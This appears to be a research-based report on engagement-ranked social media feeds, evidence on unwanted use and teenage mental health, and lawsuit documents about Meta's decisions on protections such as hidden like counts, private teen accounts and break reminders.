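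### What Twitter users said about their tweets

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement ranking with what people say they want. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

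Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary). But they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

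In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with recent tweets in chronological order. The participants, however, were hardly more satisfied with the ranked feed, and were less satisfied with its political tweets. Overall, though, they did not dislike what the algorithm chose. They were paid online workers, younger than Twitter users in general. They judged only the top of each feed, which was mostly text, so results for a video feed could be better or worse.

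*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. The study looked at personal values instead of ratings of single posts. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the researchers surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each person's algorithmic feed with posts from the accounts they followed. X was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with the person's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with what they disagree with. But people can want to read things that conflict with their values, if only to know what the other side thinks, so the mismatch does not prove that the posts were unwelcome.

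### Paying people to use their phones less

The best evidence on unwanted use comes from an experiment in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). Economists split addiction into habit formation, where using something now makes people use it more later, and self-control problems, where people plan to cut down and then don't. The experiment measured each separately.

In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group was still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

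To measure self-control, the researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Setting a limit was optional and earned no money, but 89% of the group did so. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks. This suggests that they did not want all the time they spent on these apps.

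Allcott and colleagues then used these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems made worse by habit accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Unlike the 16% reduction, that figure depends on the model's assumptions. The effect also varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of those surveyed did not want to change how much they used their phones.

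A feed can leave most people better off even if they spend more time on it than they would choose to. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives its users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay.

Platforms show advertisements during unwanted viewing time too. If self-control problems caused 31% of a platform's viewing time, a design that removed all of that time would also remove up to 31% of the platform's ad impressions at the same ad load, though probably a smaller share of its revenue.

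The experiment may overstate some effects and understate others. The researchers guided participants through setting their limits, and a tool hidden in a settings menu would have achieved less. But the model's estimate rose when they reweighted the volunteers to resemble the American population. The study also took place early in the pandemic, before short-form video had spread across every large platform, and did not include TikTok.

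### Does short video make self-control harder?

The newer evidence on short video is thinner. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) classified 27% of 1,590 TikTok users as highly likely to be addicted. That label depends on the questionnaire score researchers choose as the cut-off, and American psychiatry's diagnostic manual does not list social media addiction as a disorder.

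Experiments with interruptions come closer to testing the two-selves model. If people are watching deliberately, a brief pause should irritate them but not change their minds. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, had 84 people watch short videos in a laboratory with an app that periodically showed them their live camera image, a selfie, their name or a black screen. The cues interrupted mindless viewing and helped people stop of their own accord. Participants were most willing to use the black screen, which the researchers had meant as a control. Some said they preferred their faint reflection in it to the camera image.

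*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) followed 104 people outside the laboratory for seven days on four short-video platforms. Each person received an ordinary pop-up and visual and vibrating interruptions that gradually grew stronger. People's responses depended partly on how well they generally regulated their behaviour, which suggests that no single interruption will suit everyone.

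Both results fit the idea that a pause gives people a chance to decide deliberately whether to continue. But interruptions also make the app more annoying, and some people may stop for that reason. Neither experiment estimates what share of short-video viewing is unwanted, which the 2020 experiment tried to do for older apps.

### Can people say what they want?

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that stated preferences are unreliable too. Chen and colleagues review psychological research showing that people overestimate how strongly, and for how long, they will react to future events. In one study, people predicted their enjoyment of an event better when they knew how a stranger had reacted to it than when they knew about the event itself. Collaborative filtering similarly uses other people's reactions to predict what a user will like.

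Chen and colleagues compared people's predictions of their own film ratings with those of recommender systems. They used 551 cases in which a MovieLens member predicted their rating of an unseen film and then rated it at least a day later. The members' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own system and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger systems that the researchers trained. Members evidently knew things about their tastes that the data didn't include, though the systems did as well or better on old films with many ratings. But choosing a film takes some thought, and predicting a rating correctly is different from sticking to a plan late at night when the next clip is already playing.

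Giving people what they ask for can also have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's tweets by stated preference, anger and partisan hostility fell, but largely because tweets from the other political side dropped out. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Stated preferences can also depend on the moment. *Compass* (2026), a tool that prompts people to reflect while they scroll through short videos, led them to state and refine their preferences more often, but their reflections tended to drift towards whatever was on the screen.

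People may also say they want high-quality news because that is the respectable answer. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They deliberately excluded people without this gap, so the study helps explain how young adults think about it but not how common it is.

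Considered preferences, as *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) calls them, are a better standard than clicks or survey answers. They are the choices people would make with adequate information, a wider range of options and enough self-control. The time-limit experiment comes closest to measuring them, because participants set limits in advance that affected their own phone use. It also partly answers the complaint that surveys are unreliable, because setting a limit is behaviour, as scrolling is. A platform that treats behaviour as evidence of what users want has to account for both.

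### From adults to teenagers

The Twitter audit and the time-limit experiment included only adults, and the TikTok audit used automated accounts. Allcott and colleagues found similar main effects among participants under 30, whose average age was 24. This suggests the effects do not depend heavily on age among adults, but the researchers say their data provide no direct evidence about people under 18.

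Developmental psychologists, among them Laurence Steinberg, have found that self-control keeps improving through the teenage years and into the twenties, while the appetite for excitement peaks in late adolescence. By about 16, many teenagers reason as well as adults when they are calm and have time to think. But for several more years, they tend to do worse than adults when a reward is immediate or friends are watching. Feeds offer immediate rewards and often an audience of friends. In the two-selves model, a typical 14-year-old would probably have a higher *p* than a typical adult and be worse at predicting how long a visit will last.

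Allcott and colleagues similarly suggest that young people may form habits more easily and be less aware of their own self-control problems, in which case the adult estimates are too low for them. They also point out that teenagers may get more out of social media, because they rely on it for entertainment and friendship. Teenagers could therefore spend both more wanted and more unwanted minutes on it than adults do, and experiments on adults cannot show which difference is larger. Laboratory tasks also cannot show how a particular teenager will handle a particular feed, because self-control varies greatly among people of the same age.

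Teenagers' considered preferences are also harder to use as a comparison. Many teenagers may not have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and Allcott and colleagues expect them to show little demand for tools that limit it. If few teenagers switch on a platform's voluntary time limit, that is weak evidence that they are happy with the time they spend.

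## What is known about how feed design affects young people?

Extra time on a feed is a problem only if it harms young people or replaces something better. Autoplay could lengthen teenagers' visits without harming most of them. The teenagers who most need help might not benefit from a time limit, even if it shortened their visits. There is good evidence that design features lengthen use. The evidence that longer use harms some young people is weaker and more disputed, and researchers have barely begun to test whether particular protective design changes improve minors' health.

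### Features and viewing time

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) compared American subscribers who turned autoplay off with a control group, 76 people in all. Turning it off cut viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and made sessions 17 minutes shorter, although it added only about 24 seconds between programmes.

For *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid some users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to switch off personalised recommendations for four weeks. Afterwards these users spent significantly less time on the app than a control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. They also thought less of Douyin, perhaps because the experiment had changed how they saw it or because the non-personalised feed was dull.

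Short-form video itself seems to add to phone use. *Short-form video platforms drive mobile overuse* used a panel of 1,764 Americans to compare people who took up TikTok with people who took up Instagram or Facebook before those apps had short video. TikTok raised total phone time by up to 17% and shortened the gaps between uses by 20%. But people chose their own apps, so some of the difference may reflect who was drawn to TikTok.

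None of these studies focused on minors. The best experiment that did comes from Denmark, where researchers logged the phone use of 269 people aged 13 to 17 for six weeks. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* reports that after two weeks, each participant was randomly assigned one of three prompts on opening a social media app: to reflect, to plan how long to stay, or to wait briefly. Planning cut daily use by 34% and waiting by 38%, while reflection made no significant difference. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports that the wait lasted six seconds and that participants had been averaging 3 hours and 19 minutes a day.

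The percentages compare each group with its own first two weeks, because no group went without a prompt. But the reflection group's use did not fall significantly, so a general decline over the six weeks is unlikely to explain the other results. The prompts worked mainly by stopping teenagers from opening the apps. When participants did open an app, they stayed longer than before, and the feed itself was unchanged. The effect might also fade after a few months, since Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (2025), in *Scrolling in the Deep*, note that users become desensitised to interruptions that don't suit the situation.

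### Why testing one feature at a time can mislead

In August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to hide like counts on minors' accounts by default, but left autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations alone. In *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, Huamani and Schuettler (2026) asked Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics which features do the most harm. Livingstone replied that the evidence for each will look weaker when the features are tested separately, because "it is the combination of features that really will make the difference".

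Testing app features one at a time can understate or overstate their effects. For example, a girl who puts her phone down at ten o'clock might come back if she gets a notification or if a streak is about to expire. If only one of these features is removed, the other still brings her back, so researchers who test each one separately would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would end her evening on the app. If instead it took both features to bring her back, removing either would keep her away, and anyone who added the two results together would count the same visit twice.

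Livingstone's argument can be tested by comparing eight versions of an app, one for each combination of the three features switched on or off. Platforms could run such a test on teenage accounts within weeks, but outside researchers can rarely change an app's features themselves.

### Time, compulsion and later symptoms

Studies that follow the same children for years can show whether heavy use comes before symptoms. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* followed 2,350 pupils from 31 London schools. Pupils who used social networks for more than three hours a day at age 11 or 12 had 1.47 times the odds of more severe depressive symptoms at 13 to 15, and 1.40 times the odds of more severe anxiety symptoms, compared with those who used them for half an hour or less. If 20% of light users had depressive symptoms above a given level, about 27% of heavy users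 would, with a margin of error from about 22% to 33%.

An Australian team surveyed nearly 1,200 young people in Melbourne every year between the ages of 9 and 19. Those who used social media for two hours a day or more had slightly more mental health problems a year later, according to Xinhua's *Study in Australia links heavy social media use to poorer teen mental health* (2026). The difference was largest among girls aged 12 and 13. In 2022, Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist, and colleagues found a similar pattern in British data. Heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15.

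Even so, trouble at home could lead a child both to spend more time online and to become depressed later. Statistical adjustment can account for such causes only if researchers have measured them. Unhappy teenagers may also turn to social media for comfort.

The time people spend on social media is a poor guide to their mental health. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) summarises earlier reviews that found a correlation of 0.11 to 0.17 between time and depression, so time accounts for 1% to 3% of the variation in symptoms. For problematic use, in which people feel compelled to keep going despite the consequences, the correlation was 0.32, or about 10% of the variation. *Some social media features linked to poorer youth mental health* (Chan, 2026) describes a Singapore report that also found poor well-being more closely tied to compulsive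 use than to time alone. Part of this gap may arise because questionnaires on problematic use ask about distress and loss of control, which depressed people are more likely to report about anything.

### What happens when people cut down

Trials that randomly assign people to use less social media avoid the problem of hidden causes. Besides May and colleagues, two recent reviews have pooled such trials: *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) and *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*. The table gives the improvements in standard deviations.

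| Review | Studies | Participants | Age | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and colleagues | 10 | 1,491 | Mean of 24 | 0.25 (depression) |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 5,544 | Mean of 23 | 0.17 (well-being) |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints* | 35 | 7,160 | Mostly college age | 0.22 (depression), 0.19 (anxiety) |

An improvement of 0.2 means that the average person who cut down ended up better off than about 58% of the control group. Burnell and colleagues call this "only weak support" for restriction. The three reviews probably share many trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants also know whether they have cut down, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do.

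A newer set of experiments found no benefit. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports on four trials by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada, who registered their plans in advance and recruited more than 870 young adults. The researchers asked some participants to limit themselves to 30 or 60 minutes a day, and most of this group exceeded their limit. In the first three trials, participants had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media, and those with a 30-minute limit cut back by only 12 to 29 minutes. The trials are therefore good evidence that telling people to use social media less achieves little, but they could not show what would happen if people gave up two hours a day.

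The payment experiment by Allcott and colleagues reduced use by more, 56 minutes a day, and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of the gain came from better concentration, and the effects on depression and anxiety were not statistically significant. The voluntary limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day and raised well-being by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

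People who are already distressed may benefit more from cutting down on social media. *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025) reports a trial with 220 emotionally distressed young people, in which cutting down reduced all three.

Facebook opened at American colleges in stages from 2004, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students who had it with students who were still waiting. In 2022 they reported that its arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Students did not choose when their college got Facebook, which makes this better evidence of cause than a survey. However, most of the students were adults, and the expansion came before Facebook's News Feed and short-form video. The economists thought the likely cause was unflattering comparisons with other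 students, which a platform could encourage without ranking posts for engagement.

### Sleep

Feeds can also harm teenagers in a simpler way, by taking up time they would otherwise spend asleep. *Social Media Use and Sleep Quality in Adolescents and Young Adults*, a review of reviews, found a small effect of social media on sleep quality. It also cites an intervention in which adolescents stopped using their phones an hour before bed. They turned out the lights 17 minutes earlier and slept 19 minutes longer. In the Danish experiment, evening use fell by about 38%, which freed up to 16 minutes for sleep, though the researchers measured phone activity, not sleep.

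The benefit is harder to find outside experiments. *Longitudinal Between- and Within-Person Associations Among Screen Time, Bedtime, and Daytime Sleepiness*, a three-wave survey of adolescents, found no sign that limiting screens before bed weakened the link between an individual's screen time and sleep. But only 40% of the 710 who said at the start that they limited their screens said so in all three waves, so the survey was a weak test of limiting screens consistently.

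### Whether protective changes help

The Danish teenagers reported no loss of well-being, satisfaction or social connection. This eases concern about side effects but does not show that the prompts made anyone healthier.

In May 2026, British families tried three restrictions for a month. Some limited each app to 15 minutes a day, some imposed a curfew from 9pm to 7am, and some removed the apps. A comparison group changed nothing. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned the research, and its *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) draws on interviews with 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents.

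The curfew was the easiest to enforce and brought the most consistent reports of better sleep, though many teenagers scrolled more before nine. The 15-minute limit cut off conversations, and more families broke it than either of the other rules. Removing the apps helped some teenagers concentrate but left others isolated from their friends. These are participants' own accounts, and some families switched to a restriction other than the one they were given, so the research cannot establish how much any restriction helped.

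The teenagers' friends also kept their apps. A rule for everyone might isolate them less, because the group chat would go quiet for all of them at once. Orben is helping to run a trial in Bradford, in northern England, that can test this. NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford* describes a plan to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 and start the full trial in autumn 2026. Whole school year groups will go into either the restricted or the comparison arm, according to Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial*. For six weeks, an app will limit the restricted pupils' daily social media use, perhaps to an hour, and impose a night-time curfew. The researchers will measure anxiety, sleep and bullying, among other things.

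Even this trial will test limits on access, not changes to the feed. Nobody has yet published a large randomised trial that gave minors a feed without autoplay, or with hidden like counts, and then tracked their sleep and mood for months. Existing protections may also fail for mundane reasons. *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that researchers tested 86 child-safety features on the four platforms and found more than half broken, hard to find or missing.

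### Benefits, and who gets hurt

Social media also benefits young people. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers, 74% said it made them feel more connected to what was happening in their friends' lives, 63% said it gave them a creative outlet, and 52% said it made them feel accepted or supported. Among girls, 25% said it harmed their mental health and 50% said it hurt their sleep. Many girls presumably reported both benefits and harms. Families in the DSIT research described teenagers who planned their weekends in Snapchat groups and revised for exams with TikTok videos. In the Douyin experiment, people paid to quit altogether ended up with worse mental health than the control group.

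A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. If one teenager in twenty became worse off by one standard deviation and the rest were unaffected, the average would change by only 0.05 standard deviations. The studies of distressed youth, compulsive users and girls of 12 and 13 all suggest that harm is uneven, though none reliably identifies which teenagers are at risk. The Danish prompts cut use most among the heaviest users and those with low self-control, so a light restriction for everyone may reach some of the people at risk.

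Other parts of life can matter more than social media use. The World Happiness Report (2026) compared the life satisfaction of girls in the UK and Ireland who felt a strong sense of belonging at school with that of girls who did not. The difference was four times as large as the difference between light and heavy users of social media.

### What the researchers disagree about

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, is the best-known advocate of the view that social media harms young people on a large scale. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) ask separately whether social media is safe today and whether it caused the rise in teenage depression that began in the early 2010s. They conclude that it is unsafe and that it contributed substantially to the rise. Their evidence that it is unsafe includes sexual extortion and cyberbullying, which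 studies of screen time and mood largely miss. Few researchers dispute that these happen to large numbers of teenagers.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in a 2024 review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* that years of research had found no effects, small effects and mixed effects. She also thought it more likely that troubled teenagers turn to social media than that social media causes their troubles. The London and Melbourne studies suggest that this is not the whole explanation, since heavy use came before the symptoms, but their effects are modest, as Odgers would expect. Christopher Ferguson, who is more sceptical, writes in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* (2026) that time on social media has "basically zero" predictive value once researchers account for personality, family and school. The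 pooled trials are hard to reconcile with zero effect, at least for young adults.

The two sides cite different international data on how much social media contributed to the rise in depression. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *Executive summary*, point out that young people's happiness has fallen in North America and Western Europe, but that elsewhere, where social media is just as common, it has not fallen relative to adults'. Haidt and Rausch reply that between 2015 and 2018 the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data. Both can be true, because the figures cover different ages and years, and only one set compares the young with adults. Even if social media did little to cause the rise in depression, it could still be unsafe for some teenagers who use it now.

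Experts disagree partly because they read different studies. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) examined three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

Other disagreements would survive perfect agreement on the data, because they concern how much proof should come before action. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to use the standard of a civil trial, under which harm need only be more likely than not. They argue that making children wait until 16 for an account costs little, while missing a real harm would be catastrophic. If an unnecessary restriction costs *C* and failing to prevent a real harm costs *H*, restriction is the better bet when:

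probability of harm > C / (C + H)

If a needless restriction is as bad as a missed harm, the threshold is 50%, the civil standard. If the missed harm is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%, so Haidt and Rausch's reasoning supports a lower bar than the one they ask for. Their critics can reply that *C*, the harm done by a needless restriction, is not small. Most of the children surveyed for LSE's *Social Media Bans* agreed that an age ban would limit their freedom and rights, and some teenagers depend on these apps for friends they could not find nearby.

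The threshold also depends on the measure. If the feed turns out to be harmless, a six-second wait is a minor inconvenience, while a ban could badly hurt a lonely 15-year-old. *H* should include only the harm that a measure would prevent, which nobody has measured for most design changes. The present evidence supports mild, reversible changes such as prompts and night-time defaults better than it supports keeping every teenager off the platforms.

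### The cost that platforms do not bear

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone outside a transaction and the price does not reflect it. For example, when a platform sells an advertiser an impression at midnight, neither compensates the viewer for being tired at school the next day. The New Mexico judge made the same point by comparing the psychological harm Meta's platforms do to children to the pollution from factories.

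The harms with the best evidence are lost sleep and time that users did not want to spend on feeds, though the estimates of unwanted time come from adults. Any depression and anxiety caused by feeds would be far more expensive, but the size of that effect is uncertain. *Effect of Social Media Constraints* estimates that a short-term reduction in use worldwide could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. That figure extrapolates from trials that mostly lasted one to three weeks and involved college-aged volunteers, so it is a poor basis for deciding how much to charge platforms. A much smaller effect could still matter. If heavy use raised the share of teenage heavy users with serious depressive symptoms from 20% to 21%, there would be 10,000 extra cases per million of them, and families, schools and health services would pay for most of the care.

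The platform's loss from a remedy is easier to estimate. If the Danish waiting prompt cut minors' time by 38% everywhere and revenue fell in proportion, Meta would lose about 0.4% of its advertising revenue, based on Zuckerberg's figure for teenagers, and Snapchat would lose about 16% of its US advertising revenue, based on the Harvard estimate. Neither company's accounts would include the value of the sleep teenagers would gain.

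## What do company records show about delayed or rejected protections?

Lawsuits by American states, school districts and families have made public some of the arguments inside Meta, TikTok and YouTube over protective design changes that might reduce user numbers or viewing time. Instagram's growth staff opposed private accounts for teenagers because they expected to lose users, and a TikTok executive reportedly approved a time limit on condition that it barely affected use. The companies eventually launched several of the changes, and they say their opponents quote selectively.

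### How the documents became public

In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's internal records, and the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which ones to show the court. The fullest public selection is in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a 235-page brief in which school districts argued that their claims against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube should go to trial. At that stage, the districts only had to show that important facts were in dispute. Their lawyers had good reason to quote only the most damaging sentence from a long discussion.

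The brief mixes emails and slides from the time with witnesses' sworn testimony from years later and the lawyers' own interpretations. An email is good evidence of what its writer thought, but weaker evidence of why someone more senior made a decision. Campaigners who reuse the material can blur these differences. For example, the lawyers cite a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial) of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, for the line that "Mark is suggesting" teenagers' time spent as the top goal for 2017. Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, presents the line as Mark Zuckerberg's own words in *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025).

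The companies also influence what becomes public. Many documents cited in a related Los Angeles filing remained under seal, and others appeared only as snippets or with names blacked out, according to POLITICO's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms*. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified in August 2026 that Instagram staff routinely put a lawyer-client privilege label on anything the company would not want the public to see. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports that Meta has not responded publicly to this claim. James Beser, who manages YouTube's products for young people, said in a deposition that his team kept its chat history off because junior staff used to take old messages out of context, according to Tech Oversight Project's *YouTube* (2026).

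Company records from lawsuits cannot show what share of proposed protections the companies rejected, because both the cases and the documents were selected. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports that a federal judge picked 11 test cases from more than 3,000, and that the first settled before trial. In August 2026 four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, and many of the internal documents they showed had not been used as evidence in Meta's earlier trials that year, according to MLex (2026). The case depended on whether Meta had deceived people about its products, so the states looked for documents that contradicted its public statements. Plaintiffs have little use for records of protections that a company launched without an argument.

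TechSpot reports that Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the plaintiffs had taken documents out of context and that the company's safeguards were "broadly effective". No court has settled that argument for the documents as a whole. The Oakland judge's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* allowed the states' case to go ahead but expressly made no finding about the particular statements that the states called deceptive.

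### Goals for teenage users

Meta's documents show that it worried about losing teenagers and set out to attract more of them. One from 2018, quoted in the school districts' brief, put the "present value loss" from its decline among teenagers at about $12 billion. Another estimated that a person who joined Facebook at 13 was worth about $350 over their lifetime, more than someone who joined at any other age in their teens. New Mexico's expert attributed a lower figure of $270 to Meta, so the company evidently had more than one estimate. Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist, testified that teams that significantly raised engagement received bonuses.

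In February 2026 Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that Meta had abandoned its earlier goals for time spent. His answer does not cover the goal of recruiting teenagers, which an internal document from 2024 still called "mission critical" to Instagram's success. Mosseri said in his deposition that a fall in American teenagers' use would be "a big concern". A company can want teenage customers without wanting to harm them, so these goals do not prove that Meta rejected any particular protection for the sake of growth, and the records of individual decisions are better evidence of that.

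### Hidden like counts

In 2019 Instagram began testing a version of the app, which staff called Project Daisy, that hid the number of likes on other people's posts. Mosseri presented it as a way to take pressure off users. According to the districts' brief, Meta's researchers found that hiding the counts significantly reduced how often teenagers and adults compared likes. One employee wrote that it was among the clearest things Instagram could do to improve well-being.

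The tests also showed a 1% fall in advertising revenue and a 0.29% fall in time spent. Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice" about not counting likes, but he was not convinced that a full launch would be positive. Meta dropped the plan in 2020 and offered hidden like counts as an optional setting in 2021. Soon after the launch, 0.72% of users had turned it on. Between January 2023 and March 2025, 3.48% of young Instagram users turned it on.

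The districts' lawyers say that Meta retreated because the change hurt its business, and an employee did call it "pretty negative to FB metrics". Instagram said publicly in 2021 that some people had liked the change while others found it annoying, partly because they used like counts to see what was popular. That explanation could partly fit the research, since a statistically significant fall in comparisons can be small, and people who compare themselves less are not necessarily less depressed.

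However, the tests included adults, and Meta could have hidden the counts only for teenagers. If doing so had reduced revenue from teenagers by 1%, Meta would have lost less than 0.01% of its total advertising revenue, based on Zuckerberg's testimony about teenagers' share. Neither the immediate cost nor adults' annoyance explains why Meta left teenagers' counts visible by default. Meta's 2026 settlement with the states now includes hidden counts among the default settings for teenagers, according to Forrester's *Meta Settles For $17bn In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*.

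### Cosmetic-surgery filters

In October 2019 Meta temporarily banned filters that reshape a user's face in ways that would otherwise require plastic surgery. It then consulted 18 outside experts, and a large majority favoured a ban, citing known effects on body image and mental health, according to an internal summary quoted in the districts' brief. In May 2020 Zuckerberg decided that people could create and share the filters, but that Instagram would not promote them in its effects gallery.

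The brief quotes an internal paper on the ban that listed "competitiveness/growth" among the key considerations, on the reasoning that any restriction would probably reduce engagement if people went elsewhere. The lawyers do not name the other considerations. One witness testified that the filters were very popular and that a ban "would have felt like a competitive loss". The brief gives no measurement of how much the ban would have hurt the business.

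A senior executive wrote to Zuckerberg that the decision was wrong given the risk to minors. One of the executive's two teenage daughters had twice been in hospital, partly because of body dysmorphia, an obsessive distress about one's appearance. Zuckerberg defended the decision to the Los Angeles jury as a matter of free expression. The experts had based their judgement on existing research rather than an experiment on Instagram, so he could reasonably have thought the evidence incomplete. But the internal paper shows that his advisers also weighed the loss of users.

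TikTok later gave Meta's staff some reason to think that users could get such filters elsewhere. TikTok's safety team wrote a memo on "The Ugly Side of Beauty Filters". In 2023 the company launched Bold Glamour, which overlays make-up and idealised features on a user's face. In January 2025 Meta closed the tools that outside creators used to make Instagram filters, but it described this as a change of business priorities, not a safety measure.

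### Private accounts for teenagers

The best-documented dispute concerned whether teenagers' Instagram accounts should be private by default, so that only approved followers could see their posts. In autumn 2019 Instagram's researchers interviewed users in Los Angeles, almost all of whom thought younger people should start with private accounts. The lead researcher recommended this for every teenager. According to the districts' brief, growth staff then estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made the change, and in April 2020 Meta decided to leave the default unchanged.

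In an internal note, the researchers justified the decision by arguing that tighter defaults would make it harder for new users to form good connections with strangers. The lawyers say Meta's leaders had asked for a story to fit a decision they had already made. The lawyers quote a line to that effect from an internal document, but do not identify who wrote it.

Meta considered the question again in August 2020. Its policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching immediately. Only the growth team recommended against it, because it expected 2.2% fewer daily teenage users in five years. Meta did not launch, and an employee later wrote that "the growth impact was too high". The document recording this debate is stronger evidence than a stray remark in a chat, because it includes each team's recommendation and the growth team's reason for disagreeing.

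According to an internal estimate, private accounts would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. The lawyers multiply this by 365 and call the result 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors". But they do not show that all 5.4 million interactions involved an adult, and they assume that the daily number stayed the same all year.

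In 2021 Meta restricted messages from adults to teenagers who did not follow them. It also introduced private accounts by default for new users under 16 in the United States, as Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) points out. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that this was not a true default. New users saw a screen offering a public or a private account, with private already selected, and could switch to public with a tap. Meta extended private accounts to existing teenage users in late 2024, when it introduced Instagram Teen Accounts. The Tech Oversight Project dates Meta's first privacy defaults to 2024, which leaves out the partial change in 2021.

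The brief also contains evidence that helps Meta. The lawyers quote an employee who complained that the 2021 launch was "about looking good to regulators" and wrote that it had a terrible effect on teenage engagement and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", Meta's measures of abuse and other harmful activity. That is one person's view, and it is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day, but it suggests that some staff sincerely doubted the change would work.

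### Instagram's break reminder

The most sworn testimony concerns Instagram's Take a Break feature, which suggests that users stop after a set time. According to the districts' brief, staff wanted to test it as a default for new teenage users in 2021, but could not because managers regarded it as a "one-way door", meaning that withdrawing such a protection once it was on would look bad. Meta launched it that December as an option that users had to find and turn on.

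Very few teenagers used the tools against excessive use. The brief gives an adoption rate of 0.45%, Volichenko testified that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up the tools, and an exhibit in the Oakland trial put Take a Break's adoption at 1.8%. The figures probably cover different groups and dates. At the launch, Mosseri had written that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders in early tests kept them on. The Next Web notes that this could be true even if almost nobody turned them on.

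Mosseri told the Oakland court that "most teens didn't want it", according to The Jerusalem Post. He said the reminders had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that the early figures no longer mattered because Meta had made the feature a default in late 2024. A lawyer for Colorado replied that Meta made that change after the states had sued, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Mosseri also objected to being judged on one feature when Instagram had launched many, according to Fortune (2026).

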